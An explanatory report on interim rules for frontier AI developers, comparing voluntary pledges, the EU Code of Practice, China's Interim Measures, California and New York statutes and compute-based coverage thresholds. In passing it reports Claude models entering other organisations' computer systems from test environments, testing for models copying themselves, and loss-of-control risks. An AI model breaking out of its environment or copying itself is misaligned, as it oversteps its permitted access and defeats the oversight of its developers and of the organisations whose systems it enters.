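# Interim rules for generative AI and what stops leading developers from agreeing on them

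## What interim protocols are and why they are proposed

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, is software that uses statistical patterns in very large bodies of data to produce text, images, computer code and other material on request. The most capable of these systems are called frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced systems in existence. Because this definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is now far behind it, even though the model itself has not changed.

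An interim protocol is a set of rules, voluntary or binding, for companies that develop frontier models. It is meant to apply only until permanent law or standards replace it. Officials and companies rarely use the phrase; they speak of commitments, frameworks, codes and accords, any of which can be an interim protocol if it is meant to be temporary.

A statute, by contrast, comes from a legislature and normally stays in force until the legislature changes it. The European Union's AI Act is the largest example. A technical standard is narrower and sets out how to meet a requirement, such as which test to run and what to record. Standards under the AI Act are voluntary, but the European Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty", since companies use them to work out how to comply and authorities use them to decide what to check. A company writes its own safety policy and can change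 it alone. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and twelve had done so by December 2025.

An interim protocol covers several companies at once, though the line between it and other kinds of rules is not always clear. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised that each would publish its own policy. A statute can also be partly temporary. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

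### The case for provisional rules

Much of the case for interim protocols is that AI may advance faster than lawmakers can act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. Amodei runs one of the companies that any rule would cover, so his claim is worth checking against the dates of actual legislation. The dates for the EU's AI Act are public, in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

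| Step in the AI Act | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Council and Parliament reach agreement | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Enforcement of those rules starts | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
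| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates are so late partly because the standards were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed their August 2025 deadline.

Developers work on a shorter timescale than regulators. When Amodei wrote in June 2026, governments had been alarmed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model only months old that had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. By 9 November the company had already gone through version 5.1 and was releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade in coding, reasoning and vision. In those five months the EU started to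 enforce its rules for general-purpose models and postponed its high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

The comparison is a little unfair to legislators. The AI Act covers far more than frontier models, and Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) notes that negotiators added the provisions on general-purpose models along the way. Counted from the political agreement of December 2023, those provisions took about 20 months to apply, which is still long enough for several model releases, and 32 months to become enforceable. Narrower laws can also move faster. By August 2026, three US states had enacted laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

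In mid-2026, the United States had no federal law governing how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems, according to Trahan, who is quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Passing a law would not close the gap immediately either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill the week the draft appeared, most of it would not have begun until mid-2028.

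The other argument for interim protocols is that lawmakers don't yet know enough about which risks to regulate. According to Stanford's report, legislators risk stunting the technology if they act aggressively against every hypothetical risk, and missing the chance to steer it if they hold back, while most of the expertise is inside the companies. Citing Anthropic's own safety policy as an example, Amodei writes that a fixed list of requirements can easily end up with unimportant items taking 95% of the compliance effort and some of the biggest risks missing from the list. When that happens, a company can amend its policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

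Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more carefully. They recommend that regulators start with broad principles, closely monitor how developers meet them, build up their own expertise, and write more specific rules over time. They list the assumptions behind this recommendation, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They concede that anyone who rejects those assumptions may prefer detailed rules from the start. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want the principles to be mandatory. Their argument therefore supports rules with provisional content, but gives much less support to voluntary rules.

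The argument from limited knowledge of the risks also weakens as people learn more. Amodei used it in 2023 and 2024 to defend disclosure laws as the right first step, but by June 2026 thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation modeled on aviation's, with government power to block a release.

### The case against them

Critics mainly worry that a stopgap will become permanent, because the easiest terms for a legislature to copy are those companies have already built their procedures around. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* openly counts developers' voluntary commitments and their work with government testers among the existing "building blocks" of a national framework. Something similar has already happened in the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that became law mirrored what the industry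 was already doing. Whether that is a fault depends on how good the practice was. Schuett and colleagues want rules to grow out of supervised practice, but critics who think the practice is weak will see this as companies drafting their own law.

A stopgap can also become stricter than it was at first. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers could submit models for government testing before release, and it ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* objected that the government had kept the framework secret and that a voluntary process would probably have no force. The second objection now looks weaker. In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing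 frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and by December Hashim and colleagues had described a Senate licensing bill as in effect formalising what the administration already did. If those accounts are right, the voluntary scheme turned into something close to a licence within months, on terms that outsiders could not read, which makes the objection about secrecy look stronger.

Critics also fear that a provisional deal takes the pressure off legislators. Some companies hope for such relief. Sources at the leading laboratories said in May 2026 that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). When six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September, Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated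 the job as done, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Congress does not seem to have shared Sacks's view, since about nine weeks later it was considering three serious frontier AI bills, two of them new. None has passed, and nobody can tell whether they would have come sooner without the Accord.

Provisional measures can also be short-lived. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked developers to carry out safety evaluations, but an executive order is easier to revoke than a statute, and the next administration revoked it on its first day.

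### Who takes part

The main companies involved are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot. They know the most about the models and have the most to lose from a rule that binds them but not a rival. Several of them already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the plan as going ahead without government oversight.

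Two government bodies do much of the official testing. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The other is the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of a British government task force set up in 2023. There are also independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk.

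Legislators decide what, if anything, comes after a protocol. In the United States, these are Congress and the state legislatures, especially in California, New York and Illinois, whose disclosure laws Anthropic supported. In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council pass laws, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

### What a protocol can require, and what gets in the way

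Nearly all the demands in these documents fall into four kinds. First, developers may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Anthropic's proposed law lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Second, developers may have to disclose information such as their safety procedures and any serious incidents. Third, they may have to give outsiders access, as the SAFE AI Act would require by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Fourth, they may have to limit how quickly they make their models more capable. Limits of this last kind are by far the rarest. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address them directly. It would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

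The obstacles are competitive, legal and technical. A developer that holds a model back for three months of testing can lose customers to one that does not, and a lot of money is at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If both rivals agree to wait, they run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition. The technical obstacle is that a model that fails to complete a dangerous task in the laboratory may still complete it for a user with better tools or more patience, so a reassuring test result is only limited evidence of safety.

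### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading developers.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first global summit on frontier AI safety, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds President Biden's executive order on AI.
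- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump orders a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI announces work with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
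- Early December 2026: Congress has three frontier AI bills before it, and the White House's SI Force gives developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

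## Choosing between pledges, signed codes, temporary rules and statutes

An interim protocol can take four legal forms. Companies can make a public pledge or sign a code that an existing law recognises. A regulator can issue binding provisional rules, or a legislature can pass a statute. The form affects how soon the rules start, how precise they are, who can enforce them, and what ends them.

Connor Martin is a former deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. His staff negotiated agreements with companies, and the law required each agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies these four criteria to the White House Accord, which fails most of them. The other options meet more of the criteria, but each involves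 a trade-off.

### Pledges

Seven companies made the White House commitments of July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The most important of the eight commitments is red-teaming, in which a company's own staff and outside experts try to make a new model do harm before its release. The testers were to check whether the model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could hack, and whether it could copy itself.

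The companies also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run the model), and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Their remaining commitments were to label AI-generated sound and pictures, publish a report on each major model, research harms such as discrimination, and work on AI for problems such as disease.

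Officials meant the pledges to be temporary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented them as an immediate step while the administration worked on regulation. Under the commitments, the companies intend to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. No such federal regulation has, so the 2023 commitments still apply by their own terms, nearly two years after the Biden administration left office.

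The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024, are narrower but in one respect much stricter. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish the result before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Neither the 2023 text nor the Accord contains a promise this strict. But each company sets its own level, and it can withhold details that it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers, and no single legislature could have bound them all.

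The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is shorter than either text. It has one page of commitments and one of signatures, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it. "Super intelligence" in the title simply means AI, since that is President Trump's preferred name for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed that every developer of frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

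1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The text singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An outsider independently assesses whether the controls work.
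4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and see to it that the company deals with the problems.

The wording about computer systems reflects recent events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own testing incidents.

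Large listed companies already have a similar structure for their accounts, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But an accountant can check the books against long-established accounting standards, and the Accord contains no such standards for models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write them. For now, the auditor can check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

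The Accord and the 2023 commitments overlap less than one might expect.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming before release, with a list of dangers to look for | Monitoring in training and deployment, with a shorter list of dangers |
| Role of outsiders | Experts test the model; others report flaws | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
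| Responsibility inside the company | No general provision | A checking team and a board committee |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | No equivalent in the four layers |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model | No equivalent; reports go to the board committee |
| Security of model weights | Limits on access and a programme against insider threats | No equivalent |
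| Labels on AI-generated material | Yes, for sound and pictures | No equivalent |
| Shared standards | Join or set up a forum to develop them | Meet regularly to establish them |
| Ending | When regulations cover substantially the same issues | No date; it "may make sense to codify" the steps later |

Martin is right that the Accord is less detailed than the 2023 text. But it does make someone inside the company responsible for checking that the safeguards work, which the 2023 commitments did not. It also gives the public less information. In 2023 the companies promised to publish what they found, while under the Accord's four layers the findings go to a committee of their own directors.

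All but xAI of the six Accord companies had already made the 2023 commitments, which Nvidia joined in the September round. Ten of the original fifteen signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not part of the Accord.

Martin's sharpest criticism is of the agreement's verbs. The companies "believe" that each developer "should" implement the four layers, and no one can prove that a company has broken a belief. He finds the firmer word "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. This criticism slightly understates what the companies agreed to. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as adding near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That commitment has no deadline, measure of success or penalty, and the agreement creates no new legal duty. The president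 called the agreement "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, compared it to a constitution.

The deadlines came 65 days later, from a meeting between the companies and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the Accord. (SpaceX has replaced xAI on the government's list.) According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work a month before the standards are settled. Stan also notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's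 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the pledge easier to verify, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January for the name of its auditor, but they do not make it enforceable. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

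A pledge can also be private. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted the unpublished framework for government testing that President Trump had ordered in June. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that outsiders could not even learn which models it covers. Secrecy may be defensible for the details of a test for weapons knowledge, but it is harder to defend for the framework's scope, because a small developer that took no part in the discussions cannot prepare for a review without knowing whether it applies.

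### Signed codes

Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, as with a pledge, but the Code is tied to legal duties. The AI Act imposes these duties, which are fairly broadly worded, on every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU. Providers of the most capable models must, for example, evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code sets out one way of meeting those duties. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

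The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the much longer safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework for managing four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. This goes well beyond the Accord, which doesn't specify what the controls must contain and under which no government office receives a report.

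Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a company can rely on the Code to show that it complies. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. The Commission has warned that such companies may face more requests for information. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account a company's commitments under the Code.

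OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. No Chinese developer was on it. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow European development and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach, so it must show in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Both objections have some merit, because a code that explains a vague duty will almost always add detail that the legislature did not vote on. Meta is still bound by the duties the Code explains, and must work out and defend its own reading of them.

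For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules, and it said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

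The Code is also meant to be replaced by a harmonised standard for the same duties, and companies can rely on the Code until the European standards bodies produce one. Those bodies were late with the standards for high-risk systems, so the interim text could be in use for a long time.

### Temporary binding rules

China is the clearest case of a government issuing binding rules under the label "interim". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other government bodies on 10 July. They took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft, the shortest interval for any binding text in this section.

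The regulator moved quickly but still revised the draft after public comments. The draft would have required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could have met. The regulator replaced this with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned material, along with specific fines of up to 100,000 yuan. It exempted research and internal use, so the Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

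The main remaining duties fall on the service provider. It must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and personal information, and label generated images and video. It is responsible for the content its service generates, must stop and report illegal material, and must prevent content the state forbids, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and the authorities can suspend the service for serious breaches.

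Much of this concerns political control of speech, which other governments would not and should not copy, but the legal technique is still relevant. The Measures have no expiry date, so "interim" described only an intention, and over the next two years regulators added to them rather than replacing them. In early 2024 a standards committee issued detailed security requirements for companies preparing an assessment. By the end of that year, 302 services had completed the filing, and separate rules on labelling took effect in September 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but the 2025 plan no longer listed it. The Measures are therefore a strong example for critics who fear that a stopgap will become permanent.

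### Statutes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, but requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

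In effect, SB 53 makes the kind of policy that companies promised in Seoul enforceable. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. This allows the flexibility Amodei wants, though it also means a company with a weak framework has little to comply with.

Only California's attorney general can bring a case for these penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. European fines can be much larger. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be about $138 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be about 0.02% of revenue. Several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company in other ways, but the fine alone would not deter a leading developer.

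New York's RAISE Act became milder before taking effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, brought the text close to California's law, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, giving New York a specialist supervisor that California lacks.

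SB 53 took about twelve months from introduction to effect and RAISE will have taken about 22, both quick compared with the AI Act.

### Which law will survive

A court or Congress can set aside even a permanent state statute, and federal politicians have been trying to block state AI laws since before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws.

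An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey California's. The order also called for a legislative proposal. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted by July. The Trahan–Obernolte draft, with its three-year override, is part of the same effort. Meanwhile, states kept passing laws, and Illinois joined California and New York.

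A federal override of state laws has some merit. Following fifty different laws would be expensive, especially for a small developer, and models are used across state borders as soon as they are released. But if Congress overrides state laws before it has passed a standard of its own, voluntary rules will replace the only binding American ones for frontier developers. The case for an override therefore depends largely on whether Congress passes a federal standard with it.

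This uncertainty tends to favor promises that require little of companies over those that require a lot. A company that redesigns its procedures around a code can lose much of that work if legislators postpone or replace the underlying law. In July 2025 more than forty European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, partly because the rules were still unclear. Mistral was one of them, but it signed the Code anyway. A pledge such as the Accord is much less risky because signatories lose little if the law changes. It also gives them a say in what the eventual law contains, since they expect that legislators may one day codify the pledge's terms.

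The record of signatures fits this explanation. Meta signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord, but not the EU Code, the only one of these texts backed by fines. xAI signed at Seoul and at the White House, but accepted only one of the Code's three chapters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of these texts. The pattern is only suggestive, because the Code also differs from the other texts in substance, and its copyright chapter would probably have put off xAI even without penalties.

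Uncertainty can also lead a company to sign if one signature would satisfy several governments. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes only a narrow version of this, which lets the state accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. A broader provision would make signing more valuable, but it would also let a company choose the weakest accepted text, so the state would have to check that the alternatives were equivalent.

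Developers also have reason to be cautious about signing because a written promise can be used as evidence against them. US consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and a regulator could argue that a company deceived its customers by advertising a safeguard it never put in place. Lawyers therefore have reason to prefer "should" to "will", even if they don't know which AI law will survive.

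### Principles or precise rules

Whatever the legal form, drafters also have to decide how specific to be. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must evaluate a model for dangerous abilities by following a named procedure. A rule makes it clear what a company must do and is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether the company followed it. But it goes out of date, and it encourages companies to comply with the wording while ignoring the danger. A principle adapts better and suits a regulator who does not yet know what good practice looks like, but it leads to more argument over what it requires. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of degree that can differ between requirements.

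China moved quickly along this scale, from broad duties in the Interim Measures to numerical thresholds in the security requirements that followed in early 2024. A provider preparing its assessment should have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers should be acceptable. It should also have at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. A company can find out in an afternoon whether it passes, but it can also train a model to pass and learn very little about how the model behaves with real users.

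The EU put broad duties in the statute and more exact measures in a code that is easier to revise. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, since the principles are compulsory and a regulator watches how companies apply them. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own rules, but gives the state less power to object if those rules are poor.

The Accord contains the principles, but it lacks the legal mandate and close oversight that Schuett and colleagues want alongside them. A working group in the Super Intelligence Force may eventually provide some of that oversight, but it cannot compel a company to do anything under the Accord.

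A pledge is realistically the only option for a group of developers that wants rules within weeks, and it is more useful if it includes dates and public reports. The European arrangement seems to best combine flexibility and force, but it needs a statute first, and the United States has no federal one.

| Form | Speed | Precision | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** (2023 commitments, Seoul, Accord) | Immediate on signing; the Accord's first deadlines came 65 days later | Low, though Seoul has a strict clause on stopping | No one directly; public and political pressure, possibly consumer law | Often no date; the 2023 text runs until regulation replaces it |
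| **Signed code** (EU Code of Practice) | About 10 months from the start of drafting to use, 22 months to fines, after a statute had passed | Medium to high | The European Commission, through the AI Act | When a harmonised standard replaces it |
| **Temporary binding rules** (China's Interim Measures) | 4 months from draft to effect | Low at first, high once the detailed requirements followed | The internet regulator and other government bodies | No expiry date; regulators have added to them |
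| **Statute** (SB 53, RAISE) | About 12 and 22 months from introduction to effect | Exact on paperwork, low on safeguards | California's attorney general; New York's authorities | Repeal, a court ruling or a federal override |

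## Deciding which developers are covered

The drafters of a protocol have to decide whom it covers, whatever its legal form. The six companies behind the White House Accord agreed on what every developer of frontier models should do, but did not define a frontier model. This causes little trouble while the accord applies only to the companies that signed it. But a rule with penalties needs a definition, because a company has to know whether the rule applies to a model before it starts training it.

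### Four possible tests

The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The EU and California both use it. A developer can estimate the figure in advance, and an inspector can check it roughly against the number of chips and how many weeks they ran. But training compute measures only what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and would fall below a threshold set to cover it now. A developer can also stay under the threshold on purpose, for instance by starting from someone else's model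 and arguing that only the compute it added counts.

Measured capability is closer to what people worry about. For example, a rule could cover any model that completes a certain share of the tasks in a hacking test. But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, and somebody has to test every plausible model to find out which ones the rule covers. A developer that wants a low score can put little effort into getting the best out of its model. Tests also become outdated quickly, because once every serious model passes, they no longer separate the frontier from the rest.

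Revenue and user numbers are easier to audit. California imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier-model developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by placing its model in a small subsidiary. But a revenue threshold still misses well-funded companies that have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. User numbers also miss risks that arise before a model has customers. Amodei's first concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that work happens inside the company before the new model is released.

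A named list avoids measurement, but companies change faster than lists are updated. Inflection made the White House commitments in July 2023, and by the following March Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. A list also doesn't cover new developers until someone adds them, and whoever writes it can include or leave out companies for political reasons.

The EU combines several of these tests. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its number of business users, and can change the threshold without a new statute. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, but the state's technology department must recommend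 updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The European design looks better, since compute is an easy way to screen models at first but a poor basis for the final decision.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

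For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is 2.4 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about a quarter of California's 10^26. In the EU, the developer would have the extra duties for models with systemic risk. In California, the model would not count as a frontier model, so the developer's revenue would not matter. With the same training data, the model would need about 830 billion parameters to reach California's threshold. A developer that crossed that threshold with less than $500 million in revenue would still have the law's reporting duties but would not have to write a safety framework.

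The same formula gives some surprising results for real models, using the sizes their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above EU line | Above California line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
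| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has about a trillion, but each model uses only a small fraction of them for any one token, and only those count in the formula. Both were among the strongest open-weight models of their time, yet by this estimate both fall well below even the EU's threshold.

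### What the formula misses

The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the first stage. The same ratio would double the worked example to 4.8 × 10^25. Both the EU's and California's rules count this compute, so the formula underestimates the total that they apply to. Outsiders usually have only this estimate, because developers seldom publish how much reinforcement learning they did.

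Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model can pick up much of the large one's skill in a particular field. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the number in the worked example. The original version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

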